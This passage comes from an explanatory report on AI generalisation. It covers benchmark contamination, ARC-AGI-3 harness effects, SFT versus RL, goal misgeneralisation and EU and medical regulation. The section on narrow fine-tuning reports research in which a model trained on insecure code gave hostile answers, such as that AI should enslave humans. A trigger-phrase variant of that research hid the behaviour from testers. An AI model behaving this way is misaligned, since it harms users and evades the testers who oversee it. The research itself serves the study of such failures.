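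In a second experiment, the same team found much larger effects by adding an irrelevant remark to the questions, for instance that five of the kiwis someone had picked were smaller than average. Many models subtracted the five kiwis. Accuracy fell by up to 65%, far more than chance or harder sums could explain. The result shows that a model could score well on familiar questions while using a fragile method, but the models tested date from 2024, so it is little evidence about current ones.

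Another check uses questions published after a model's training data ends. LiveCodeBench, also from 2024, collects programming contest problems and their release dates. One DeepSeek model did markedly worse on LeetCode problems released after September 2023, around the time its training data ended. A drop like this could also mean the later problems were harder, so the tester needs to check that models with more recent training data don't show the same drop at that date. The questions also go out of date, since a problem from March is no longer new to a model trained in June.

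A model cannot have memorised the answers to a task released after its training data ends, but it may have trained on similar tasks. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) mentions that GPT-5.6 Sol beat a randomised challenge in *Slay the Spire 2*, a game released after the model's training data ends. But the game is a sequel, and players had discussed the original online for years.

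Testers can also keep their questions private. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), a report on a contest in solving visual puzzles, reports top scores only for private and "semi-private" tasks. The latter are called semi-private because testers have to send them to a company's servers to test a model that runs there, so their privacy depends partly on the company not keeping them for training.

### Contamination in SWE-bench Verified

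SWE-bench measures whether a model can repair real software. Each task comes from a bug report or feature request that developers resolved in one of 12 open-source Python projects. The model receives the report or request and the original code, and has to change the code so that hidden tests pass. OpenAI had software engineers check 1,699 of these tasks and in August 2024 published 500 of them as SWE-bench Verified, which became a standard measure of coding ability.

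The company withdrew its support 18 months later. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 tasks that the model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. Of these, 82 (59.4%) had serious flaws. In 49 tasks, the tests required details that a correct fix doesn't need, such as a particular function name that the task description never mentions. In 26, they checked for changes that the description had left out. The 82 tasks make up 16.4% of the whole set, so if none of them can be solved fairly, the highest fair score is 83.6%. The best published score at the time was 80.9%.

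GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. One task required a setting called "edit_only", which its description does not specify. The model's written reasoning correctly gave the approximate software version that introduced this setting.

To see how common such knowledge was, OpenAI had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2-Chat, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash Preview about every task, in up to 15 rounds. Each model could reproduce the original repair or exact details of the description for some tasks. Gemini did so for one task given only the task's identification number.

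The audit proves exposure but does not measure how many points each model gained from it. GPT-5 could also see the correct repair and could have revealed too much of it, although another model checked the strongest cases for this. The 31 nearly impossible tasks, worth 6.2 points, give a rough idea of the size of GPT-5.2's gain. The best score had risen by less than that, 6.0 points, in the previous six months.

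OpenAI recommended a replacement, SWE-bench Pro, on which the same procedure found fewer and milder cases of contamination. OpenAI's later audit, *Separating signal from noise*, estimated that about 30% of the tasks in SWE-bench Pro were broken, so a test with fairly little contamination can still measure the wrong thing.

### Imitation and reinforcement under changed rules

The way a model was fine-tuned may partly explain why it fails on a new version of a task. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the developer supplies correct answers and the model learns to reproduce them. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model produces its own answers and receives a reward for those that work. Tianzhe Chu and colleagues compared the two methods in *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (2025).

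The experiments used a language model with 11 billion parameters that can also process images. In one task, it had to combine the values of four playing cards in a calculation that makes 24. Jacks, queens and kings all counted as 10 during training, but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test. With an ace, a five, a six and a king, the training rule allows (10 − 6) × (5 + 1), but under the test rule the model needs (13 + 6 + 5) × 1. The other task was to follow directions through a city, which were given as compass directions in training and as left and right in the test.

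For the visual changes, they trained the model on black cards and tested it on red ones, or trained it on New York streets and tested it on routes in other cities. Both methods started from the same partly trained model and used the same amount of computation.

| Test | Before | After SFT | After RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cards in text, new rule | 11.5% | 3.4% | 15.0% |
| Cards in images, new rule | 11.2% | 5.6% | 14.2% |
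| Directions in text, new rule | 80.8% | 1.3% | 91.8% |
| Directions with images, new rule | 35.7% | 2.5% | 45.0% |
| Cards, new colour | 23.6% | 13.7% | 41.2% |
| Directions, new cities | 16.7% | 11.1% | 77.8% |

RL improved the score in every row and SFT lowered it, but the sizes of the effects call for some caution. The last row covers only 18 routes, so SFT's loss there is a single route, though RL's gain of 11 routes is too large to dismiss. With the new card rule, RL raised accuracy by about three points, and the model still failed more than four times out of five. Part of that gain came from letting the model try again after a program checked its answer and found it wrong. The gain was about half a point with one check and six points with ten.

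Chu and colleagues found that reinforcement learning did not work unless the model first had some supervised fine-tuning, which it needed to produce answers in a usable format.

Later work suggests that supervised fine-tuning itself may not cause the failure. In the card game's training data, a king always counted as 10, so "a king is 10" and "a king is worth what the instructions state" fitted equally well. In 2025 Xiaofeng Lin and colleagues varied the instructions during fine-tuning, in a similar card game and a box-pushing puzzle, and the models then followed new instructions much better. This is the same remedy as varying sequence lengths in the copying task, which made the positional shortcut less useful than the general rule. Adding worked-out reasoning to the training answers helped with harder problems.

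RL and SFT also use the same training problems differently. If a model solves a problem with probability p and is rewarded 1 for success and 0 for failure, the variance of its reward is p(1 − p). The variance is 0.25 for a problem it solves half the time, 0.01 for one it solves 99% of the time, and zero for one it never solves. RL therefore learns little from problems that are far too easy or too hard, while SFT imitates the answers to all of them. *Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* (2026) likewise looks for the cause in the data, and proposes filtering the SFT examples to close the gap. It also notes that small models can reason better after SFT on a stronger model's answers than after RL.

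Chu's results therefore hold for SFT on uniform data with a fixed set of rules. Many developers use SFT this way, but the results don't show that learning from given answers always leads to memorisation.

### Unfamiliar games in ARC-AGI-3

The card game changes one rule of a known task, while *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) is meant to avoid known tasks altogether. The test was designed by the ARC Prize Foundation, a non-profit that makes tests for AI, and consists of small puzzle games on a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours. A player can press a few keys, undo a move or click on a cell, but receives no rules, instructions or goal and has to work these out by playing.

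The designers left out letters, numbers and familiar symbols, and tried to avoid resembling existing games. They also checked that the games differ from one another. If a single program can solve two games and is at most half as long as their two separate solutions combined, the games are probably too similar. For example, two games that each have a 200-line solution would fail this check if one 200-line program could solve both.

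The score depends on how many moves a player needs compared with people playing the same game for the first time, so trying every option lowers the score. People can solve all of the games, but not everyone can do so efficiently. OpenAI estimates from the records of human play that the average tester would score about 48% on the public games.

When the foundation released the test in March 2026, the best models scored below 1%. Buntz (2026), in *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark, near-perfect with custom adapter*, gives the best score from that period as 0.50%, which includes a rescoring in April. The later scores come from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* and its running list, *Results*.

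| Date in 2026 | Model | Harness | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | Standard | 0.50% |
| 9 July | GPT-5.6 Sol | Standard | 7.78% |
| 24 July | Claude Opus 5 | Standard | 30.16% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | Standard | 62.7% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | Provider Adapter | 99.9% |
| 9 November | Claude Fable 5.2 | Not stated | 97.72% |
| 10 November | Gemini 4 Carbon | Not stated | 99.09% |
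| 17 November | GPT-6.2 | Not stated | 100.00% |

GPT-6's score on the running list is 99.95%, the same as the Provider Adapter result, so the November scores probably come from that harness too. The rise from 62.7% to 100% therefore does not measure two months of progress.

### Why the harness matters

A harness is the software around a model that controls what information the model keeps between steps and which tools it can use. Under ARC Prize's Standard harness, the model must select which notes to keep after each step. The Provider Adapter harness uses the memory features that the model's developer designed for it. It preserves the model's hidden reasoning between steps and condenses long histories to fit in the context window.

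These differences matter when the player has to learn a game by playing it. OpenAI had complained in July that the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest moves once the history grew too long. GPT-5.6 Sol therefore had to work out the game again at each turn. When its reasoning was kept and its history condensed, its score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%.

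The effect is even larger for GPT-6 Astra. Its two headline scores come from slightly different reasoning-time settings, but the comparison is just as striking at the same setting.

| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |

With the Standard harness, Astra made up for its poor memory by reasoning more at each step, but extra reasoning made almost no difference with the other harness.

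ARC Prize values the Standard harness because it tests models from different companies under the same conditions, and believes that a future general system should be able to cope with those conditions. It now reports results from both harnesses. OpenAI considers its own settings the better guide because its products use them. Both arguments are sound, but they concern different uses of the score. For tracking progress since March, the comparable figures are 0.50%, 30.16% and 62.7%. A company deciding whether to use an agent needs a test of the whole system, including the memory and tools it will use. In either case, the result doesn't carry over to a different harness, just as a test of one trained network doesn't carry over to another trained with a different random seed.

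### General ability or training on similar tasks

These gains could reflect a growing general ability to learn new tasks. The test games were not public, so the models are unlikely to have memorised their solutions. With the Provider Adapter harness, Astra also needed fewer moves than the median successful human on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. Its notes contained lists of planned actions and compact rules for how objects moved, as one would expect from a player who had understood the game. ARC Prize had earlier attributed Claude Opus 5's score to stronger logical reasoning, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*.

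Alternatively, training may have begun to include games of this type. A developer can ask a model to invent thousands of similar tasks, check the solutions with a program, and train on the successful attempts. ARC Prize believes that this happened, deliberately or not, with its two earlier tests, in which the task is to infer a rule from a few pairs of coloured grids. The model receives the colours as numbers. In one run, Google's Gemini 3 correctly referred to 3 as green and 6 as magenta, although the instructions had not mentioned the colours or the name of the test. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* reports that OpenAI's o3, which drew wide attention in 2024 for scoring 75.7% on the first of these tests, had trained on the test's public examples.

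The sharp rise after March fits both accounts. Models improved greatly on many other tasks over the same months, but developers could also study the 25 public games and make more like them. Quick understanding of a new game does not show which account is right, because a person who has played hundreds of puzzle games also learns the next one quickly. The gap between harnesses does not show this either, since the model's training was the same in both.

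Scores on the three tests give some evidence that skill at one puzzle format does not automatically extend to another. In October 2026, a version of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 94.5% on the oldest ARC test, 78.1% on the second and 5.81% on the games. Meta's Muse Spark Open scored 89.0%, 57.5% and 0.42%. These are not the leading models, though, and the harness may account for part of their low scores.

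Testing the leading models on tasks in a very different format is a better way to separate the two accounts. Laurente-Ticong's *OpenAI Leads a Humanoid Robot Benchmark* describes one such test from November 2026. Nine models wrote programs to control a simulated humanoid robot and had five practice runs per task before they faced unfamiliar rooms. GPT-6.2 Astra came first with 71 points out of 100. All nine models steered the robot through a warehouse without touching the packages, but none got any laundry into a washing machine, and they placed only five dishes in 90 attempts to load a dishwasher.

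Much of the trouble was in grasping objects, so this is only partly a failure to adapt to new tasks. It does show that a perfect score on unfamiliar games is a poor predictor of success in unfamiliar rooms. ARC Prize notes that its games have fixed rules and definite goals, and does not claim that Astra has general intelligence. The scores most likely reflect both better reasoning and more practice on similar tasks, but outsiders cannot tell how much each contributed without knowing the training data.

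### Keeping the skill but pursuing the wrong aim

A score shows how often an agent fails in a new setting, but not how it fails. The agent may lose its skill, like a robot that cannot grip a plate. Or it may keep its skill but use it for something its developer did not want, which researchers call goal misgeneralisation.

Lauro Langosco and colleagues demonstrated this in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) with CoinRun, a simple video game. The agent starts at the left of each level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin, which is the only source of reward. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end. When the researchers moved it elsewhere, the agent still avoided the obstacles expertly but often ran past the coin to the end of the level.

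The reward was correct throughout, but "get the coin" and "go to the right-hand end" earned the same reward in every training level, so training did not favour the first. The agent had learned a shortcut, like the pneumonia networks that recognised the hospital. An agent that learns a shortcut may competently pursue the wrong goal, which can do more harm than acting incoherently.

Success rates can hide the problem. In *CoinRun* (2023), a later replication, an agent trained on 100,000 levels got the displaced coin in 59.13% of the test levels. A simple baseline agent got it in 55.50%, so the trained agent probably got most of these coins only because they were on its path. It may have done slightly better than the baseline only because it was better at staying alive.

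Langosco's team then placed the coin at random in a small share of the training levels. Even a few per cent of such levels made the agent much more likely to pursue the coin, and the failure became rarer as the share grew. The cows and camels in the earlier example needed a far larger correction because the animal's shape was a reliable guide only 80% of the time, whereas going for the coin is right in every level. If the coin is placed at random in 2% of levels and an agent that always runs right picks it up in half of those, that agent misses the reward in 1% of all levels. An agent that seeks the coin gets the reward in every level, so it has a small advantage overall.

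*Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that a CoinRun agent trained with coins spread over only the rightmost 20% of the level learned to find them anywhere, so the variation need not cover every position. This is encouraging for developers who know what to vary. The designers of CoinRun could see that the coin never moved, but in a large training set nobody may notice which two aims always coincide.

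### Narrow fine-tuning with broad effects

The intended goal failed to transfer in the CoinRun experiments, but Jan Betley and colleagues found in 2025 that an unwanted tendency can transfer much further than intended. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on about 6,000 examples in which a user asks for coding help and the assistant supplies code with undisclosed security flaws. They then asked the model questions unrelated to programming, such as what it wished for or what to do when bored.

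On eight selected questions, the fine-tuned model gave harmful or hostile answers about 20% of the time. Some stated that AI should enslave humans, and others recommended dangerous activities. The original GPT-4o gave no such answers. The researchers call the effect emergent misalignment. They had selected questions that brought it out, and on a wider set the rate was about 6%.

Two control experiments help to identify the cause. A model fine-tuned on secure code showed no such change, so fine-tuning on code was not enough to produce it. Another model was fine-tuned on the same insecure code, but with the users' requests rewritten to say that they needed it for a computer-security class. It showed no such change either. The code was identical, so the difference must lie in what the examples implied about the assistant. The original examples fit both "write insecure code when asked for code"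 and "be an assistant that harms its users", and the original model partly learned the second, broader rule.

Researchers at OpenAI reported later in 2025 that training on a few hundred harmless examples was enough to restore normal behaviour in a model affected in this way. Finding the problem can be harder than fixing it. Betley and colleagues also trained a model to write insecure code only when the request contained a certain trigger phrase. The model gave hostile answers to unrelated questions when the phrase was present but seemed normal otherwise, so a tester who did not know the phrase would have found nothing wrong.

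## Generalisation as a requirement in law and medicine

Developers of most software can decide for themselves how to test a model under new conditions, but regulators increasingly influence how systems that read X-rays, rank job applicants or assess credit are tested. Regulators rarely specify how well a model must perform on new data, so developers still have to turn the legal wording into a quantitative test.

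### The EU AI Act

Two articles of the European Union's AI Act bear directly on generalisation in the systems it classes as high-risk. The European Commission's *Article 10*, the official online text as amended in July 2026, requires training, validation and test sets to be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors. Where the intended purpose requires it, they must also reflect the particular "geographical, contextual, behavioural or functional setting" in which people will use the system. Several datasets can meet these conditions jointly, so a developer whose main hospital treats few older patients can add data from another hospital.

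The Act makes it easy to show compliance with its requirement about the setting. According to Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 122*, a law firm's copy of the Act's explanatory text, authorities should presume that a system meets this requirement if its developer trained and tested it on data from the intended setting. The presumption depends only on the data used, so a model that made mistakes on 30% of those data would still benefit from it.

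The European Commission's *Article 15* covers results. High-risk systems must achieve an "appropriate level" of accuracy and robustness and perform consistently throughout their life, and the instructions for use must state the level of accuracy and how the developer measured it. The article gives no figures and does not mention testing at new sites. If a model finds 90% of cases at one hospital and 75% at another, it is unclear from the wording whether that counts as consistent performance. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) identifies legal shortcomings in these provisions.

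Neither article applies to high-risk systems yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (European Parliament and Council, 2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, moved the start date to 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment and credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. A system already on the market by its start date must comply only if its design later changes significantly, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. An X-ray model that goes on sale in July 2028 and never changes significantly might therefore never have to meet Article 15, unless its maker intends it for public authorities.

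Medical devices could still get separate treatment. Osborne Clarke's *Digital Regulation* describes a Commission proposal from December 2025 to apply the Act to them only to a limited extent. The Omnibus did not make that change.

### The missing standards

Harmonised standards are supposed to supply the detail that the articles lack. If a developer follows one, the law presumes that the system meets the matching requirement. In 2023 the Commission asked two European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, to write these standards. They missed deadlines in April and August 2025, according to the European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025, last updated October 2026). The delay was one reason for postponing the high-risk rules. The new dates are fixed, and Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) warns companies not to expect a further extension if the standards are late again.

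Only one harmonised standard, EN 18286, was available by October 2026. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) describes it as specifying a quality management system for organisations that provide AI. Arthur Cox's *Horizon Scanner* (2026) explains that it gives a presumption of conformity with Article 17, on quality management. A company can therefore follow a recognised standard for its procedures, but not yet for measuring robustness or judging whether its data are representative.

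StandICT.eu's *Artificial Intelligence* lists a draft standard that defines metrics for how representative, relevant, complete and correct a dataset is. *AI trustworthiness framework*, a draft in the catalogue of the German standards body DIN, covers accuracy and robustness. It is not specific to any sector, so it is unlikely to specify how many collapsed lungs an X-ray model must detect. In November 2026, the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* called for more openness about how the standards are made.

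### American and international texts

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published its voluntary AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023. The framework treats robustness and generalizability as one property, a system's ability to maintain its performance "under a variety of circumstances". This is more realistic than the "any circumstances" of the ISO standard quoted in the first section, but developers still choose the circumstances. NIST recommends that organisations show that a system is valid and reliable, and document the limits of its generalizability beyond the conditions in which it was developed.

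For medical devices, the International Medical Device Regulators Forum issued ten principles of good machine-learning practice in January 2025, building on a 2021 text by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and its Canadian and British counterparts. Under these principles, developers should use data that represent the intended patients, keep test data independent of training data, test under clinically relevant conditions, and monitor models in use. Independence applies to the site and equipment as well as the patient, so randomly splitting one hospital's images is not enough. The principles don't set a required level of performance.

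The FDA's rules on planned updates come closest to requiring a measured result. A significant change to an authorised device normally needs a new application. Under guidance from December 2024, a manufacturer can instead submit a predetermined change control plan with the original application. The plan lists the intended changes, explains how the manufacturer will make and test each one, and assesses the benefits and risks. If an update passes the tests in the plan, the manufacturer can release it without applying again. The plan may also allow different versions for different hospitals.

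| Text | Legal force | What it asks for | Process or measured result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 10 | Binding from 2027 or 2028 | Data suited to the setting of use | Process |
| AI Act, Article 15 | Binding from 2027 or 2028 | Appropriate and consistent accuracy and robustness | Result, but without a figure |
| NIST framework | Voluntary | Evidence of validity, documented limits | Process |
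| International principles | Not binding | Independent tests in relevant conditions, monitoring | Process |
| FDA change plan | Optional, but the manufacturer must keep to it | Updates that pass tests agreed in advance | Result, with figures set in each plan |

A developer who follows all the general rules and guidance could still release a model that works badly at another hospital, unless someone sets a suitable minimum level of performance. General rules could hardly set one minimum for every use, because the harm from a missed case varies so much.

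### A test plan for an imaging model

Suppose a company has a model that flags collapsed lungs on chest X-rays and wants to sell it to emergency departments in three countries. Article 15 requires the model to perform consistently. The company could turn this requirement into the following plan, in which all numbers are illustrative.

| Part of the plan | Choice |
|---|---|
| Intended sites | Emergency departments in three countries, adult patients, scanners from three manufacturers |
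| Held-out sites | 15 hospitals, five drawn at random in each country, none of which supplied data for development |
| Sample | X-rays taken in sequence at each hospital until 50 show a collapsed lung, about 1,000 if 5% of patients have one |
| Subgroups | Two sexes, two age groups, three scanner manufacturers and three countries, with at least 220 collapsed lungs in each |
| Pass mark, average | Lower 95% confidence limit for sensitivity of at least 85% |
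| Pass mark, each hospital | At least 40 of the 50 collapsed lungs found |
| Pass mark, each subgroup | Lower 95% confidence limit for sensitivity above 80% |
| False alarms | At most 10% of the other patients at any hospital |

The sample should include only X-rays taken before treatment, because otherwise the model could pass by recognising chest tubes, the shortcut described earlier. Two radiologists should read the images without seeing the model's answers, and the company has to finalise the model and its alarm threshold before the test starts.

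The minimum of 220 for a subgroup comes from a standard formula. Let p₀ be the sensitivity that the model must exceed and p₁ the one the company expects. The number of ill patients required is about

n = [ (1.96 √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + z √(p₁(1 − p₁))) / (p₁ − p₀) ]²,

where z depends on how often a model that really has sensitivity p₁ should pass. For a 90% chance of passing, z is 1.28. With p₀ = 0.8 and p₁ = 0.9, n is 137. But the plan has ten subgroups, and if their results were independent, a good model would pass in all ten only 0.9¹⁰ = 35% of the time. A 99% chance in each raises the overall chance to 90%. It needs z = 2.33, which gives n = 220. The formula treats patients as independent, so the company would need still more if patients at the same hospital tend to resemble one another.

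The 15 hospitals supply 750 cases of collapsed lung, 250 from each country. A subgroup with less than 29% of the cases, such as patients imaged on the least common make of scanner, will fall short of 220, so the company has to collect more X-rays from that group.

Fifty cases are too few to measure one hospital's sensitivity precisely, but they are enough to detect a serious failure. If the true sensitivity is 70%, the model has an 8% chance of finding 40 or more of the 50. At 75% it has a 26% chance, so the test can miss a moderate failure. A stricter rule would reject more good models. Even under the present rule, a model with a true sensitivity of 90% everywhere has a 13% chance of failing in at least one of the 15 hospitals.

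The margin for the average depends on how much the hospitals differ, as in the earlier example with four hospitals. If the results from 15 hospitals have a standard deviation of 6 points, the margin is 2.14 × 6/√15 = 3.3 points. A model that averages 90% then has a lower limit of 86.7% and passes.

If the model fails and the company repairs it, the company needs to test it again at new hospitals, because results from the first 15 influenced the repair. The company should also publish each hospital's result, not only the average, since a buyer may resemble one hospital more than the others.

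Satisfactory results at all 15 hospitals, even if perfectly measured, would not guarantee good results everywhere. If the model would fail at 18% of all suitable hospitals, a random sample of 15 would still include none of those hospitals about 5% of the time, since 0.82¹⁵ ≈ 0.05.

### External or local validation

Researchers disagree about how to respond to this uncertainty. The traditional view is that a model must perform well on patients from independent institutions before doctors use it. Sacha Bleeker and colleagues supported this view in 2003 with a model for detecting serious bacterial infections in feverish children. Its AUROC was 0.83 on the 376 patients used to develop it and 0.76 after a correction for overfitting. On 179 new patients it was only 0.57, little better than the 0.5 expected from guessing, so a hospital that relied on the corrected figure would have overestimated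 the model's performance. The Epic sepsis model is a more recent case that supports external testing.

Joseph Futoma and colleagues argued in *The myth of generalisability in clinical research and machine learning in health care* (2020) that researchers should find out when, how and why a model works instead of demanding that it work everywhere. A model that works only at the hospital that built it can still help that hospital's patients, so failure elsewhere is not always a reason to reject it.

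In *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* (2023), Ben Van Calster and colleagues argued that a successful external validation only shows how a model performed in one place and period, because patients differ between hospitals, hospitals measure things differently, and both change over time. They called for many external validation studies to measure how much performance varies, followed by monitoring and updating.

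In the same year, Alexey Youssef and colleagues argued in *Nature Medicine* that recurring local validation should replace external validation. Each hospital would test a model on its own patients before using it and repeat the test regularly, much as software companies keep checking their systems after release.

Biologists have reached a similar position. *Wildlife imaging shows that AI models aren’t as smart as we think*, from the University of Exeter, describes a paper by Thomas O'Shea-Wheller and Katie Murray, *Deep learning in biology faces a transferability crisis* (*PLOS Biology*, March 2026). They use examples from species identification and diagnostic imaging to argue that benchmark scores don't reliably indicate how a model will perform in a new place. O'Shea-Wheller says the only reliable way to find out is to test the model in the specific use. That is true of how accurate the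 model will be, but benchmarks can still help to choose which models to test, because, as Miller and colleagues found, the ranking of models often stays the same on new data even when every score falls.

The dispute is about how well a model's results at other hospitals predict its performance at the next one. A single external study would be enough if performance barely varied between hospitals, while only local tests would be useful if it varied without limit. Published results lie between these extremes. In the review by Patel and colleagues, the first Epic model's AUROC varied too widely to predict performance at any one site well, but it was lower than Epic's own figures at every site, which gives buyers reason for caution.

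The main difficulty with relying on local tests alone is the time they take. For the X-ray model, a local test with 50 cases needs about 1,000 X-rays. A large hospital that takes 20 a day collects them in 50 days, but a small one that takes four a day needs 250. If the small hospital repeats the test every year, it will be testing for most of each year, and its scanner or treatment may change before a test is finished. For a condition that affects one patient in 200, the small hospital would need almost seven years to collect 50 cases.

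External results can make a small local test more useful. The 6-point standard deviation in the test plan includes chance. With 50 cases and a sensitivity of 90%, chance accounts for 18 of the 36 squared percentage points of variance, and true differences between hospitals account for the other 18. If a small hospital has only 20 cases and the model finds 15 of them, the local result is 75%. The chance variance with 20 cases is 45, so the best combination of the local and external results gives the local one a weight of 18/(18 + 45) = 0.29. The combined estimate is 0.29 × 75% + 0.71 × 90% = 85.7%.

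That calculation assumes the hospital is typical of the group. If none of the 15 hospitals used its make of scanner, the external average is a poor guide, and the combined estimate could hide a real failure. The hospital should then give more weight to its own 20 cases and examine each of the five misses.

Youssef's proposal would therefore place too great a burden on small hospitals if it meant giving up external validation altogether. Every hospital would have to discover separately that a model is bad, and some would discover it only after using the model on patients. Testing at independent sites before release avoids that duplication, and a local check afterwards catches failures specific to one place. Hospitals that cannot run a full check could share the work with others that have similar patients and equipment.

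### Errors of context

Local testing becomes harder when the right answer depends on the setting. Michelle Li, Marinka Zitnik and colleagues, writing in *Nature Medicine* in February 2026, use the term "contextual errors" for answers that seem plausible but miss important information about the patient or the situation. For example, an assistant might recommend a scan that the local hospital cannot perform, or a drug that is standard elsewhere but unavailable in the patient's country.

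This is a concept shift, because the correct answer for the same patient record depends on the country. A benchmark with one correct answer per question cannot detect it. Training on data from both countries is not enough by itself. If drug A is the recommended answer in half the training records and drug B in the other half, and nothing in the records identifies the country, a model can only guess between them. If the input includes the country, a single rule can give the correct answer in both countries.

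Li and colleagues propose models that adjust their reasoning to the setting when they answer, without retraining. This is more a research programme than a tested remedy. Such models are also harder to test, because the tester has to vary the context while keeping the patient the same and check that the answer changes only when it should.

### Monitoring after release

A model that passes its local test can still get worse when the hospital buys a new scanner, changes a treatment or starts admitting different patients. Checking the inputs is quickest because it requires no diagnoses. A hospital can compare this month's X-rays with those from the local test by brightness, patient age or type of scanner. It can also train a classifier to tell the two sets apart, as in the 2010 estimate of divergence.

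A hospital that makes 50 such comparisons a week, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, can expect 2.5 false alarms a week. Some real changes are also harmless, such as slightly brighter images that the model handles well. Because input checks can miss a concept shift, they cannot replace checks against diagnoses.

However, hospitals learn diagnoses late and only for some patients. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 patients have a collapsed lung and the model flags 45 of them. Doctors confirm those 45, but they learn of only two of the five missed cases, when the patients return in pain. The hospital's records show a sensitivity of 45/47, or 96%, when the true figure is 90%. A radiologist could re-read a random sample of the unflagged X-rays to correct this. If the model also wrongly flags 10% of the other patients, 860 X-rays are unflagged. A sample of 200 would contain only about one of the five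 misses, so the hospital would have to continue the checks for a long time.

Once labels are available, a hospital must decide when a rise in errors is large enough to act on. Ordinary confidence limits are unsuitable because they allow for only one look at the data. A monthly test with a 5% false-alarm rate has a 46% chance of at least one false alarm in a year, if the months are independent. Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring Risks in Test-Time Adaptation*, describe a method by Podkopaev and Ramdas that avoids this:

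1. Use labelled data from before release to calculate an upper limit U on the model's original error.
2. Choose a tolerance ε, the rise in error that the hospital is willing to accept.
3. After each new batch of labelled cases, calculate a lower limit L on the average error since release. The formula for L makes it valid at all times together, however often someone checks.
4. Raise an alarm when L exceeds U + ε.

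If U is 11% and ε is 3 points, the alarm sounds when the hospital can be confident that the average error since release is above 14%. The chance of ever raising a false alarm stays below a level fixed in advance. This guarantee holds however the data change, provided the cases are independent and the loss is bounded.

The average error since release changes slowly once a model has been in use for a long time. If the error is 8% for two years and then jumps to 20%, the average takes another two years to reach 14%. A hospital should therefore restart the calculation at regular intervals, such as every quarter, and divide the permitted chance of a false alarm among the periods.

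### Recalibration and automatic updates

Retraining is not always necessary when performance falls. If a model still ranks patients correctly but its probabilities are too high or too low, the hospital can recalibrate it by fitting two numbers, a and b, to local data:

new log-odds = a + b × old log-odds.

The log-odds of a probability p is ln(p/(1 − p)). Suppose an illness has become more common, rising from 8% to 12% of patients, but looks the same as before. The population's odds have risen from 0.087 to 0.136, a factor of 1.57, so every patient's odds should rise by the same factor. In the formula, b is 1 and a is ln(1.57) = 0.45. A patient with a predicted risk of 20% has odds of 0.25, which become 0.39, a risk of 28%. Fitting a and b takes far fewer labels than fitting a whole network. But recalibration with a positive b leaves the order of the patients unchanged, so it cannot raise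 the AUROC or repair a model that has begun to rely on the wrong feature.

Recalibration can also go wrong if the model's alarms affect the outcomes. Imagine that a model correctly predicts a 40% risk of a complication for a group of patients, that doctors treat everyone above 30%, and that treatment halves the risk. The hospital then records complications in 20% of the group. An update based on these records would lower the prediction to 20%, the patients would no longer receive treatment, and their risk would return to 40%. Article 15 requires developers of systems that continue to learn after release to reduce a related kind of feedback loop, in which biased outputs influence later inputs. To avoid the loop in this example, the hospital has to record who received treatment and account for it when updating the model.

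Test-time adaptation methods go further and update a model automatically, using only the unlabelled inputs it receives in use. A common version changes the weights so that the model becomes more confident in its answers. This can help when a new scanner makes familiar images look slightly different, but a model can also become perfectly confident by giving every image the same label. Schirmer and colleagues report that earlier work found cases where accuracy fell almost to zero, often without visible warning.

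They extended the alarm to models that keep changing and to data without labels. Their version uses the model's uncertainty in place of its errors. Suppose 6% of cases in the original labelled data were both uncertain and correctly classified, and 30% of new cases are uncertain. If the share of uncertain but correct cases has not grown, at least 30% − 6% = 24% of the new answers must be wrong. This bound also holds if that share has grown by no more than the share of confident mistakes. Each update changes which cases count as uncertain, so they reset the threshold every time, using the original labelled data. In their experiments the alarm detected harmful changes reliably and raised no false alarms.

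However, the guarantee limits false alarms, not missed failures. If a model becomes confidently wrong, the share of uncertain cases stays low and the alarm may never sound. A hospital that allows automatic updates can guard against this by keeping the original version running in the background. To find out which version is more accurate, a radiologist then needs to read only the X-rays on which they disagree, because on the rest both are right or both are wrong.
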